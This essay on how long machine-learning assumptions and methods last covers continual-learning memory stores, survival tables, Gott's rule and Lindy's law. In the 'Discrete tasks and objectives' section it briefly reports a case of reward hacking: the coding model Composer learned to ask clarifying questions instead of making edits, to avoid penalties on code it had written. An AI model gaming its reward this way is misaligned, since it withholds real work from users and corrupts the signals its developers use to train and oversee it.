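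When an agent using Mistral Large learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times the rate with document search alone. When it also received the correct actions after each failure, its success rate rose to 2.6 times the document-search rate, and it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that document search alone had never solved. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7%. Because the same requests were repeated, a corrected agent had more or less seen the answer, so the smaller gain from success-or-failure feedback is more impressive. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

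Their other experiment separates the effect of the stored text from that of the model's weights. Mistral Large gained 22.4 percentage points from reading Claude's rules, and Claude gained 6.6 from reading Mistral's. The useful knowledge was therefore in a growing collection of text that a different model could use.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) warns that, with such stores, a rule learned from one kind of programming error may turn up in the instructions for another. It's fair to call the assumption weakened, because the model at the centre still has a fixed number of weights while the system around it doesn't.

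### Discrete tasks and objectives

In 2018 it was normal to train one model to translate and another to classify film reviews. General pretraining has largely ended that, because a model trained on text of every kind picks up many skills that nobody named as tasks. Before Qiu and colleagues did any training on Countdown, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 could already solve 31.2% of the puzzles, although the half-billion version solved only 0.1%. (Both had been through general training in following instructions, which may have included similar arithmetic.)

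Reinforcement learning has brought back separate tasks. Developers collect thousands of maths problems and software repairs, each with its own test of success. Delgrange observes that reinforcement learning is now also used for vaguer aims such as coherence and safety, but an algorithm still needs a number to maximise.

Composer's rewards come from users doing whatever they happen to be doing, which is about as far from a set task as current training gets. Training still had a definite objective, though, and Composer learned to exploit a flaw in it. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the number of edits falling and changed the reward. The word "objectives" therefore still describes how engineers train a model well,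 even though "discrete tasks" has become a poor description of what the model is for.

### Probabilistic inference

The item that Gauthier marked as heresy has held up well, at least on a loose reading. Language models learn by maximising the probability they give to the actual next token. The loss is 1 bit if that probability is ½ and 2 bits if it is ¼. Even the model that Sarkar and colleagues trained without gradients used this measure. Its loss was 3.40 bits per character, which corresponds to a typical probability of 9.5% for the right character. The transformer's loss was 3.58 bits, which corresponds to 8.4%.

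Reinforcement learning maximises reward instead, but the version that penalises drift from the original model is still linked to probability, because its best policy has the same form as Bayes' rule. That policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 1 and every other answer earns a reward of 0, an answer with a reward of 1 rises from a probability of 0.2 to about 0.40.

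On a stricter reading, learning by inference means keeping probabilities over the possible settings of the weights and revising them as evidence arrives. Leading systems instead keep a single setting, as most neural networks did in 2018.

One group of challengers, energy-based models, gives each possible answer a score called an energy, which is low when the answer fits. The scores needn't add up to 1, so the model avoids a sum over every possible answer. To produce an answer, the model starts with a guess and adjusts it to lower the energy. A 2025 paper on energy-based transformers reported that they improved with extra data and computation up to 35% faster than standard transformers, but the models it tested were far smaller than the leading ones.

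Joint-embedding models also avoid probabilities, by predicting a compact summary of the missing part of a scene and ignoring details such as the exact movement of leaves. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could pick up and place objects in unfamiliar laboratories 65% to 80% of the time. This result is promising for robots, but there is no comparable result for language.

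### The count after eight years

| Assumption | Verdict | Main reason | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, then release | Weakened | Cursor retrains every few hours, but released weights stay fixed | Gone, if saved notes count as learning |
| Stationary, independent data | Weakened | Reinforcement learning changes its own data | Holds for pretraining |
| Discrete actions | Holds | Language models choose tokens | Weakened, if robot models count as leading systems |
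| Effects specified by the designer | Gone | Agents write and run their own programs | Holds, if it means a fixed set of tools |
| Gradient-based learning | Holds | Evolution strategies remain experimental | Safer still, if it includes any local search |
| Parametric models | Weakened | Attention and memory stores grow with the data | Holds for the weights alone |
| Discrete tasks or objectives | Weakened | One model serves many tasks, but training still needs scores | Gone for tasks, holds for objectives |
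| Probabilistic inference | Holds | Models learn by maximising likelihood | Never true, if it means probabilities over weights |

Counting MDPs, one of the nine assumptions is gone, five are weakened and three hold. For Gauthier to be right, at least five must be gone by the deadline, which is 2038 at the earliest. Engineers weakened most of the weakened assumptions by adding something to the old arrangement, such as a memory store beside fixed weights, rather than replacing it as the car replaced the horse.

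Eight years is too short to estimate reliably how fast the assumptions are disappearing, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each assumption has the same constant chance of disappearing each year, independently of the others. At a rate that would remove five of the nine in twenty years on average, about 2.5 should be gone after eight, and the chance of exactly one being gone is 19%. At a rate that would remove only one in twenty years on average, that chance is 28%. The one disappearance so far therefore favours the slower rate by about 1.5 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

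The result depends much more on which assumptions are judged gone. If the item about effects meant a fixed set of tools, none of the nine would be gone, and the count would favour the slower rate by about 12 to 1. If discrete tasks and specified effects were both judged gone, the count would favour Gauthier's rate by about 5 to 1. The assumptions also aren't really independent, since a model that kept learning after release would undermine both of the first two in the table.

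## How long other machine-learning methods lasted

Gauthier's nine assumptions have had only eight years to fail, but other parts of machine learning have records going back decades. The table below covers twelve of these parts. An item counts as leading while the best systems for its main job usually rely on it, which is the third sense of "in use".

Two of the twelve are formalisms. A hidden Markov model describes a process whose unseen states change at random and produce something observable, as the sounds of a word produce a recording. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the previous few.

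Six are methods, if we count network designs. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, and a support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes of examples by the widest possible gap. Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters. LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory. The other two are backpropagation and the transformer.

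The other four are tools, software packages for building neural networks.

| Item | Introduced | Led | Years | Displaced by | Where people still use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov models (speech) | 1970s | 1985–2018 | 33 | Neural networks that turn sound directly into text | Finding genes and related proteins |
| N-gram models (text) | 1948 | 1980–2015 | 35 | LSTMs, then transformers | Filtering training text |
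| Logistic regression (yes-or-no outcomes) | 1944 | 1970– | 56+ | – | Medicine, credit scoring |
| Backpropagation (training networks) | 1986 | 1986– | 40+ | – | Nearly all neural networks |
| SVMs (classifying text) | 1995 | 2003–2015 | 12 | Deep learning | Small data sets |
| Convolutional networks (images) | 1989 | 2012–2021 | 9 | Transformers | Phones, medical scans |
| LSTMs (text) | 1997 | 2014–2018 | 4 | Transformers | Forecasting time series |
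| Transformers (text) | 2017 | 2018– | 8+ | – | Language models |
| Theano | 2008 | 2010–2015 | 5 | TensorFlow | A descendant runs in statistics software |
| Caffe | 2013 | 2014–2016 | 2 | TensorFlow, PyTorch | Older vision systems |
| TensorFlow | 2015 | 2016–2019 | 3 | PyTorch | Commercial products |
| PyTorch | 2016 | 2019– | 7+ | – | Most AI research |

The dates for SVMs come from counts of the algorithms named in papers published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for language-processing research. *Using the Full-text Content of Academic Articles* (2020) finds that SVMs became popular in 2003, and *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (2026) finds that their influence dropped sharply after 2015. Most of the other dates for when a method led are round estimates based on milestones, such as the 2012 image-recognition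 contest, and could be off by several years.

How far SVMs have declined also depends on what counts as "in use." *Exploring Motivations for Algorithm Mention in the Domain of Natural Language Processing* (2026) sorted papers by why they mentioned SVMs. After 2015, fewer papers used SVMs or compared other methods with them, while more merely described them, so counting mentions alone would underestimate the decline.

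Logistic regression has the longest lead in the table. Business Over Broadway's *Top Machine Learning and Data Science Methods Used at Work* lists it among the four methods used most by the over 16,000 data professionals whom the data-science website Kaggle surveyed in 2017. *From inference to prediction* (2026), a study of machine learning across the sciences, finds that it is still the most frequent technique, at 11%, compared with 7% for neural networks and 4% for deep learning. But its share has been falling since 2016, most of all in the health, life and social sciences.

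Ordinary practitioners change their habits slowly. In KDnuggets' *Top Data Science and Machine Learning Methods Used in 2018, 2019* (2019), a poll of 833 readers, the top 17 methods were the same as in the previous poll, though SVMs were among the methods that declined most and deep learning rose most. The software company JetBrains likewise reports in *Data Science* that regression and tree-based methods "remain prevalent". Many people who answer these surveys are new to the subject, so their answers may partly reflect what introductory courses teach. In Kaggle's *State of ML & Data Science 2021* (2021), just over 55% of data scientists had less than three years' experience of machine learning.

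### Lifetimes that haven't ended

Four of the twelve still lead, so nobody knows how long their leads will last. PyTorch's seven years are a censored observation, meaning we know only that its lead will last longer than that. Leaving such cases out makes lifetimes look too short, because the longest leads are the most likely to be unfinished. Treating them as if they ended today has the same effect.

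Censoring probably affects the 2020 study of ACL papers. In that study, LSTMs and word2vec, a method for representing words as lists of numbers, both first appear in 2013 and reach their greatest influence in 2015. But SVMs and most of the algorithms whose influence was growing also peaked in 2015, probably because the data stopped about then. If so, the two-year rise of LSTMs and word2vec is only a lower limit.

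In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way to use unfinished lifetimes. As *History of applications of martingales in survival analysis* (2010) explains, earlier calculations had grouped deaths into intervals of one or five years, and Kaplan and Meier realised that the method worked just as well with intervals as short as one liked. Medical researchers still use it, for instance in *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026), which gives the formula as

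S(t) = Π (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ), multiplied over every event time tⱼ up to t

Here S(t) is the estimated chance of lasting longer than t, nⱼ is the number still at risk just before tⱼ, and dⱼ is the number of events at tⱼ. For the twelve items, an event is losing the lead.

| Years of leading | Still at risk | Loses its lead | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | Caffe | 11/12 = 0.92 |
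| 3 | 11 | TensorFlow | 0.92 × 10/11 = 0.83 |
| 4 | 10 | LSTMs | 0.83 × 9/10 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 9 | Theano | 0.75 × 8/9 = 0.67 |
| 9 | 6 | Convolutional networks | 0.67 × 5/6 = 0.56 |
| 12 | 5 | SVMs | 0.56 × 4/5 = 0.44 |
| 33 | 4 | Hidden Markov models | 0.44 × 3/4 = 0.33 |
| 35 | 3 | N-gram models | 0.33 × 2/3 = 0.22 |

Between years 5 and 9 the number of methods at risk falls from eight to six, though none lost its lead in that period. PyTorch and transformers have led for only seven and eight years, respectively, so they count as survivors for those years and then leave the calculation. After year 35 the survival estimate stays at 0.22 because backpropagation and logistic regression still lead.

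The estimate first falls below one half at 12 years, so the median lead is 12 years. The median of the eight finished leads alone is 7 years.

Twelve items are far too few for a reliable answer. With the standard margin of error, the share that lasts longer than 12 years could be anywhere from about 14% to 75%. A single judgement can also change the result a lot. Many working vision systems still use convolutional networks, and if we counted these networks as still leading after 14 years, the median would rise from 12 years to 33.

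### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance that something that has lasted until now will end in the next year. A simple estimate is the number of losses divided by the total years of leading. The twelve items have led for a combined 214 years, with eight losses, so the average hazard rate is 8/214, or about 3.7% a year.

| | Losses | Years of leading | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 years | 4 | 54 | 7.4% |
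| Years 5 to 12 | 2 | 44 | 4.5% |
| After year 12 | 2 | 116 | 1.7% |
| Tools | 3 | 17 | 18% |
| Methods | 3 | 129 | 2.3% |
| Formalisms | 2 | 68 | 2.9% |

The hazard appears to fall with age, but this may only reflect the mix of items. Three of the four early losses were software packages. The items that remain after those losses are mostly methods and formalisms, so the average hazard would fall even if no single item became safer as it aged.

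The clearest pattern is that tools are short-lived, and other evidence supports it. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) tracked how many scientific papers cited each language model over time. Citations typically peaked about 3.6 years after a model's release, and they rose faster and fell more steeply with each generation of models. This is consistent with newer models displacing older ones but doesn't prove it.

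Research topics seem to fade faster still. According to *Paper Espresso* (2026), the median AI topic took 8 months to reach its largest share of papers and only one month to lose half of it. The one-month figure probably overstates how fast topics fade, because the study included topics with as few as 15 papers. A small topic's best month is partly luck, so we should expect a sharp drop the next month even if interest hasn't changed.

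The table provides no evidence that formalisms outlast methods. Their hazards are too close to tell apart. Logistic regression and backpropagation account for 96 of the methods' 129 years, and without those two the methods' hazard would be 9% a year. The classification is also debatable, because logistic regression is as much a way of stating a problem as a way of solving one.

If the event were instead disappearance from teaching, it would not have happened to any of the eight formalisms and methods, because students still learn about all of them. If-then rules were also still taught after expert systems went out of fashion.

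### Two Markov models that lost their lead

The two formalisms in the table are closely related to the MDP. A hidden Markov model is a POMDP without actions or rewards, and an n-gram model assumes that the next word depends only on the last few. Both were leading methods for more than thirty years, until neural networks that could use much more of the past overtook them.

Suppose the words "the machine" occur 1,000 times in a collection of text and "is" follows them 150 times. A three-word model, which predicts each word from the two before it, gives "is" a probability of 0.15 after "the machine". Such estimates are reliable only if each pair of words occurs many times. A vocabulary of 100,000 words has 10 billion possible pairs and 10¹⁵ possible runs of three words, so using more preceding words soon leads to contexts that nobody has ever written down. Neural networks avoided this problem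 by treating similar contexts alike, and engineers then had much less reason to limit the number of preceding words.

Tabular Q-learning needs a short state for the same reason. If networks can generalise across long histories, that reason for preferring short states weakens, as it did for n-grams. This is the most worrying precedent in the table for the MDP. But neural networks can also work inside an MDP, as in DQN, which kept the Bellman equation. The n-gram model had no similar part that neural networks could keep, because it only predicted the next word.

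A method that loses its lead can regain it, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate treats the loss as final. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020) found that interest in neural networks declined as SVMs became popular from the mid-1990s. A history of neural networks written in 2000 would probably have recorded them as dead, yet they later displaced SVMs. Similarly, statistical methods for language were popular in the 1950s, faded at the end of that decade, and returned in the 1990s.

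### The methods nobody remembers

The table has survivorship bias because it includes only items that somebody remembered. Hardly anyone compiling such a table today would think of structure grammars, which first appeared in 1980 and peaked in 1982, according to the 2020 study of ACL papers. Every item in the table also once led its area, which most published methods never do.

The bias could be very large. Adding twelve forgotten methods that each led for three years would cut the table's median from 12 years to 3.

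Adding the MDP would make the problem worse, because we would be including it only because people still ask about it.

A fairer approach is to start from a list that somebody made before the outcomes were known, and follow every item on it. Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997), a standard textbook of its time, has ten chapters on ways to learn:

- concept learning, which narrows down the rules consistent with the examples
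- decision trees
- neural networks
- Bayesian learning
- instance-based learning, which compares new cases with stored ones
- genetic algorithms
- learning sets of rules
- analytical learning, which reasons from prior knowledge
- combined inductive and analytical learning
- reinforcement learning

After 29 years, two of the ten methods, neural networks and reinforcement learning, clearly shape the leading systems, and practitioners still use several of the others, especially decision trees. Two in ten is well below the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 44% for the same period, but the comparison is loose because most of the ten weren't leading methods in 1997. The MDP was on the list, in the chapter on reinforcement learning.

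Another list gives a similar result. *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Loe and colleagues) reproduces the 30 most frequent keywords from about 20 AI journals between 1990 and 2014. Six are fairly specific methods: neural networks, genetic algorithms, fuzzy logic, SVMs, swarm intelligence and particle swarm optimisation. Only neural networks still shape the leading systems. MDPs and reinforcement learning aren't among the 30, so a forecaster who followed only the popular terms would have missed them.

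Even an old list somewhat over-represents long-lived methods. A method that lasts thirty years can appear in thirty annual conference programmes, and one that lasts two years in only two, so a list from any single year is more likely to include the longer-lived method. Sampling methods in the year they first appear avoids this bias. *Measuring scientific buzz* (2018) did this for new keywords introduced between 2003 and 2014, 38,245 in conference papers and 46,252 in journal papers. It allowed two more years for them to reappear, drew a survival curve for each group, and compared the curves with a log-rank test, which checks whether one group loses members faster than chance would explain.

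A researcher could do the same for machine-learning methods using the proceedings of NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the field's main conferences. Thinking Machines, a data-science company, has already analysed 7,241 of the conference's papers from 1987 to 2017. The researcher would list every method proposed in, say, 1990, decide beforehand what counts as falling out of use, and trace each method to the present. Most probably fell out of use within a few years.

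The researcher would need to read the papers, not only their titles. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, reports that the number of titles mentioning large language models at AAAI, another large AI conference, rose from one in 2022 to 264 in 2025. But he notes that in 1983 the conference put 19 papers in a category called Expert Systems and only 6 of them had "expert" in the title, so a search of titles for that word would have missed about two-thirds of the category.

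### Cristianini's analysis of a field's success stories

The computer scientist Nello Cristianini (2014) looked for changes in AI's paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, rather than in single methods. He analysed the contents of the longest-running series of AI conferences. In his account, a research community often conveys its assumptions and values implicitly, through the success stories it chooses as examples of good work, so a change in those stories can reveal a paradigm shift.

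The most recent shift that Cristianini (2019) identifies in *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* is to machine learning from large amounts of data, which he says began in the late 1990s. Earlier researchers had treated chess as the model of intelligence and tried to write explicit rules for language and vision. The new approach succeeded first in machine translation and handwriting recognition, then in product recommendations and spam filters. These systems found statistical patterns, and their designers no longer needed to understand the underlying mechanism. In a later book chapter, he comments that recommender systems now represent AI better than programs that prove theorems.

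This approach may detect a decline earlier than counting words, because researchers may stop admiring a method before they stop mentioning it. But it relies more on judgement, since somebody has to decide which stories matter. By this standard, the MDP has probably declined somewhat since DQN and AlphaGo, because the most celebrated systems now are language models that learn mainly by predicting text.

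*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* also follows Kuhn and divides the field's history since the mid-1960s into four paradigms: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning and general intelligence. That makes three shifts in about sixty years, or one every twenty. Another historian could merge machine learning with deep learning, which would leave two shifts, or one every thirty years. In the article's account, an old paradigm may coexist with a new one.

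### How old the cited papers are

A formalism from 1957 might seem less likely to last if machine-learning researchers forget old work quickly. Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, examined about 71,500 papers on language processing. About 62% of the works those papers cited were from the previous five years, and only 17% were more than ten years old. The median age of cited works rose from 1990 to 2014, then started to fall.

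The fall was unusually large in language processing. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) found that the share of the field's citations going to works over ten years old had dropped 12.8% from its peak in 2015, against 2.2% in other fields. But Nguyen and Eger's *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) found the same pattern in other parts of AI. It analysed about 300,000 papers from 15 fields, and the average age of references in AI fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022.

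Nguyen and Eger attribute the fall in the average age of cited papers to the pace of the field rather than a bias against old work. A simple calculation supports this explanation. If the number of papers grows at a steady rate g and authors cite all past papers equally, the average cited paper is about 1/g years old. Growth of 8% a year gives an average of 12.5 years, and growth of 15% gives 6.7. Faster growth could therefore explain the whole fall in the long run, even if attitudes to old papers had not changed.

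Longer reference lists also make the share of citations going to old works harder to interpret. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that the average NeurIPS paper cited about 11 works in 1987 and about 61 in 2022. If 3 of the 11 and 10 of the 61 were more than ten years old, the share of old works would have fallen from 27% to 16% while their number more than tripled.

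Some kinds of research do rely on very recent work. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and found that papers with industry funding cited newer work than papers without funding. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that papers on reward models, which predict the scores people would give a language model's answers, cited works 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for papers on the older subject of evaluation metrics. This matters for MDPs because reward models are part of how engineers now apply reinforcement learning, and the people working on them seem to read little of the older literature.

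But people can use an idea without citing its source. Researchers who train a network by backpropagation seldom cite the 1986 paper, and those who define an MDP often cite a textbook or nothing. *On the Evolution of A.I. and Machine Learning* (Audibert, Lemos and colleagues, 2022) mapped citations at the main AI conferences from 1969 to 2019 and found that authors don't keep their influence for long, while papers can stay relevant for longer. Formalisms may last longer than either, but citation ages would not show it.

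Language models may soon distort these figures as well. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) finds that they tend to cite older works than human authors do, even when the comparison is limited to works from before 2024, which could have been in the training data of every model tested. If researchers let language models choose references, the average age of cited works could rise again without any renewed interest in older ideas.

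## Estimating remaining life from age, in years and in research effort

Survival analysis needs a collection of comparable lifetimes, and few exist in machine learning. A cruder method estimates remaining life from a foundation's age alone.

### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of this method in 1969 while looking at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. According to the retelling in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000), Gott reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so he had a 50% chance of having come during the middle half of the Wall's life. If he was at the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life was over and it would stand for another 24 years, three times its age. If he was at the end, it would stand for another two years and eight months, a third of its age. The Wall came down 20 years later.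 Gott published the method in *Nature* in 1993 as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*.

The general rule takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that something is t years old and that we have come across it at a random moment of its life. The chance that this moment falls in the first tenth of its life is one in ten, the chance that it falls in the first quarter is one in four, and so on. The thing will last at least x more years if our moment falls in the first t/(t + x) of its life. So

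P(at least x more years) = t / (t + x)

This probability is one half when x equals t, so the median remaining life is the present age. In 1969 the Wall was 8 years old and had a 29% chance (8 in 28) of standing for at least another 20 years. The central 95% interval for remaining life runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times the present age.

MDPs are 69 years old, counting from Bellman's 1957 paper. The rule gives them an 85% chance of lasting until 2038, the earliest date for judging Gauthier's guess, and a 70% chance (69 in 99) of lasting 30 more years. The 95% interval for their remaining life runs from under 2 years to about 2,700. These estimates also depend a good deal on when we start counting.

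| Counting from | Age in 2026 | Chance of 30 more years | 95% interval for remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley's stochastic games, 1953 | 73 | 71% | 1.9 to 2,847 |
| Bellman's paper, 1957 | 69 | 70% | 1.8 to 2,691 |
| Q-learning, 1989 | 37 | 55% | 0.9 to 1,443 |
| DQN, 2013 | 13 | 30% | 0.3 to 507 |

The best starting date depends on what "in use" means. For teaching and theorems, 1957 seems right. For how long MDPs will matter to machine learning, 1989 might be better, and for leading AI systems alone, the count could hardly start before DQN.

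Gott has tested the rule on much shorter lives. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) describes a test on all 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows running on the day his article appeared. *Marisol* had been open for 7 days and ran for 10 more, while *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for 2,663 more. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reports that 42 of the shows had closed by 2016, all within their 95% intervals. Gott also followed the 313 world leaders in office on the day the article appeared, and counted successes in 295 of the first 312 cases (94.6%).

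This is the success rate he predicted. But each interval's upper bound is 1,521 times its lower bound, so only an unusual show would fall outside it.

### Lindy's law and its two versions

Lindy's law, a more general form of the same idea, holds that the expected remaining life of something that doesn't wear out grows in proportion to its age. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long each other's careers would last. The essayist Nassim Taleb popularized it in 2012. In his example, a book that has been in print for forty years should stay in print for another forty.

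If the law holds at every age, lifetimes must follow a power law. For something that has already reached age t, the chance of reaching a total age of T is

(t / T)^α

where α (alpha) is a constant that sets how quickly the chance falls. With α = 1 this is Gott's rule. But as Ord points out, people state the law in two incompatible ways. If the *median* remaining life equals the age, α is 1. If the *mean* remaining life equals the age, α is 2. They can't both be right, because with α = 1 the mean is infinite, owing to a small chance of enormously long lives.

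Taleb later proposed a mechanism that gives a third value for α, one half. In it, everything starts with the same robustness, which drifts up and down at random, and a thing dies if its robustness falls to some minimum.

| Assumption | α | Median remaining life of MDPs | Chance of 30 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median remaining life equals age | 1 | 69 years | 70% |
| Mean remaining life equals age | 2 | 29 years | 49% |
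| Robustness drifts at random | ½ | 207 years | 83% |

Some real lifetimes do show the broad pattern. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) fits survival curves to six groups of Wikipedia content, and the hazard rate falls with age in all six. By its figures for the main text of articles, content ten times as old is about a fifth as likely to go out of date by the next day. The paper suggests a selection effect, since editors have repeatedly approved any content that has survived many edits.

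In *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) apply the law to signals from alien civilisations. They expect long-lasting transmitters to be rare because transmitters need energy to keep running, but they make an exception for relics, which can last without anyone maintaining them. An MDP is more like a relic in this respect, because a definition doesn't need energy to last. However, Balbi and Grimaldi assume that the law holds for technology and don't test it.

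### Alexander's estimates for AI paradigms

The blogger Scott Alexander applied the law to AI in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He was arguing against people who say that artificial general intelligence must be far off because language models can't lead to it and it would take a new paradigm. He dates the transformer to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010, so he expects an advance as revolutionary as the transformer in nine years and one as revolutionary as deep learning in sixteen. He puts the 25th percentiles at three and five years.

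These figures are correct under Gott's rule. The chance that the wait ends within x years is x/(t + x), which is one quarter when x is a third of t. The chance therefore reaches one quarter at 3 years for the transformer and 5.3 years for deep learning.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applies the same method to the current run of AI progress, which Alexander dates from 2019. He expects it to last another seven years "on average" and gives a 22% chance that it will end within two. The 22% (two in nine) follows only from the median version of the law, so "on average" has to mean the median. In the mean version, the chance would be 40%, and the two 25th percentiles for new paradigms would drop to 1.4 and 2.5 years.

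The choice of landmarks matters even more. Alexander's list also includes chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and models that reason at length before answering (2024). If the 2024 advance counts as a new paradigm, the rule gives about two years until the next. His list has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and deep learning, so a forecaster applying the rule in 2009 would have given only a 2% chance of a comparable advance within a year.

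His estimates also concern when something new will arrive, and it may not replace what came before. The transformer was a revolution by his standard, but it is a kind of deep learning and engineers still train it by backpropagation. Even if a new paradigm arrives within three years, MDPs could be part of it.

### Caves and the old dogs

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's rule has no general predictive power. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age. The rule gives each dog an even chance of living that long, and Caves offered odds of two to one. Gott refused to bet. Caves (2008) reports in *Predicting future duration from present age* that he would have won all six bets.

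Gott replied that his rule applies to a random dog from the full list, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. Caves accepts this but thinks it concedes his objection. About half the dogs in any large group are in the first half of their lives, but it doesn't follow that a particular twelve-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24. Gott's published predictions, however, are about particular things whose age he knows.

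To see where the argument goes wrong, suppose that one show runs for 10 weeks and another for 100. Somebody who visits the city at a random time is ten times as likely to find the longer show running. But if it is running, the visitor is only a tenth as likely to catch it in its fifth week as in the case of the shorter show. The two effects cancel. Learning that a show is in its fifth week therefore rules out shows that close sooner, and tells the visitor nothing else. In general, if S(t) is the share of such things that last longer than t, then

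P(at least x more years) = S(t + x) / S(t)

This matches Gott's rule only if S(t) falls in proportion to 1/t. Caves thinks this assumption is reasonable only for things with "no identifiable time scales", and dogs obviously have one. Gott answers that the two effects cancel for someone with data on lifetimes, but not for someone who starts out knowing nothing about them.

Both men accept the rule as a last resort, and Gott agrees that data can give a better estimate. When his article appeared, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days. Gott's rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The record of earlier presidents narrowed this range to between 72 and 4,295 days. The constitutional limits and the chances of death, resignation and re-election narrowed it further, to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton stayed in office for another 2,795 days.

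The two formalisms in the last section's table lost their lead at a rate of 2.9% a year, which implies that MDPs have about a 41% chance of lasting another 30 years. Everything in the table that had already led for more than 12 years lost its lead at 1.7% a year, which implies about a 60% chance. Both chances are lower than the 70% estimate, but each rate is based on only two losses, so neither is much reason to abandon that estimate.

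### Known causes of death, and the moment of asking

A forecaster may also know something about how the end will come. Caves gives the example of a prisoner who knows that gas will fill the room 30 minutes after a timer starts, and who wakes to find that 20 minutes have passed. The prisoner has ten minutes left, but Gott's rule gives a two-in-three chance of having more than that.

There is no known fixed limit on how long MDPs will last, but some developments could make them obsolete. Neural networks may remove the need for short states, as they did for the n-gram model's short contexts, and much language-model training already does without value functions. These are reasons to estimate a shorter remaining life than the one based on age alone, but the age-based rule gives no way to calculate how much shorter.

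We may not be asking at a random time either. Gott says he wouldn't use his rule at a wedding, because guests are there to see a marriage begin. People probably start to ask whether a formalism will last mainly when it has become prominent or someone has proposed a rival, and both are true of MDPs. If that tends to happen late in a formalism's life, the rule will overestimate how long it has left.

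### When the Lindy effect holds

Ord's paper explains when we should expect older things to last longer. If everything has the same known hazard rate, age is irrelevant. A radioactive atom that has survived for an hour is as likely to decay in the next hour as a new one. Taleb attributes the effect to some things becoming tougher under stress, which lowers their hazard rate as they age. But Ord shows that the effect can also appear when nothing gets tougher, as long as we don't know the hazard rate.

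Suppose that half of all new formalisms are fragile, with a hazard rate of 10% a year, and half are sturdy, with a rate of 1%. A new formalism has about a 40% chance of lasting 30 years. After 69 years, about half of the sturdy ones are still in use, but only one in a thousand of the fragile ones. A formalism that has lasted that long is almost certainly sturdy, so its chance of lasting another 30 years is 74%, even though its hazard rate has not changed.

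Ord's general case replaces the two kinds with a hazard rate that could equally well be anything from zero to some maximum K. The share that survives to age t is then

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

The exponential term soon becomes negligible, leaving 1/(Kt), which gives Gott's rule. Pierre-Simon Laplace found much the same result in the early nineteenth century. He imagined drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white. If the first 69 balls are all white, the chance that the next 30 will also be white is 70%.

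The result holds only if hazard rates can be arbitrarily close to zero. In the example with two kinds of formalism, the lowest rate is 1% a year, so a formalism that had lasted 690 years would have only a 74% chance of lasting another 30. Gott's rule would give it 96%.

Ord also uses radioactive isotopes to show why the choice of comparison group matters. Every hour without decay is a sign that an unidentified sample decays slowly, but once we know which isotope it is, we learn nothing more from its age. The last section's table raised the same problem by mixing tools with formalisms. Knowing that something is a formalism already gives us part of the information we would have got from its age.

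Even things that wear out can follow the law. If the hazard rate grows in proportion to age but we don't know how steeply, α is 2, and a 69-year-old formalism has a 49% chance of lasting another 30 years. The effect disappears only if the hazard rate grows exponentially, as it does for elderly people.

That exception could matter here. MDPs don't wear out, but the number of people who might come up with something better has been growing roughly exponentially.

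### Counting research instead of years

Ten people working on a subject for a decade put less pressure on its methods than ten thousand would. It may therefore make more sense to measure a formalism's age in research effort, the total researcher-years spent on the field, and to apply Gott's rule to that.

Suppose that the cumulative total doubles every ten years, and call today's total 1. In 30 years it will have doubled three times, to 8. MDPs have survived 1 unit of research and would have to survive 7 more, so

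P(30 more years) = 1 / (1 + 7) = 1/8

The estimated chance of survival falls from 70% to 12.5% when we measure age in research effort instead of years. The lower figure depends heavily on how fast research grows. The table below counts only the research done since each starting date, which lowers the figures slightly.

| Cumulative research doubles every | Chance of 30 more years, from 1957 | From 1989 |
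|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 2% |
| 10 years | 12% | 12% |
| 20 years | 33% | 28% |
| 40 years | 51% | 41% |

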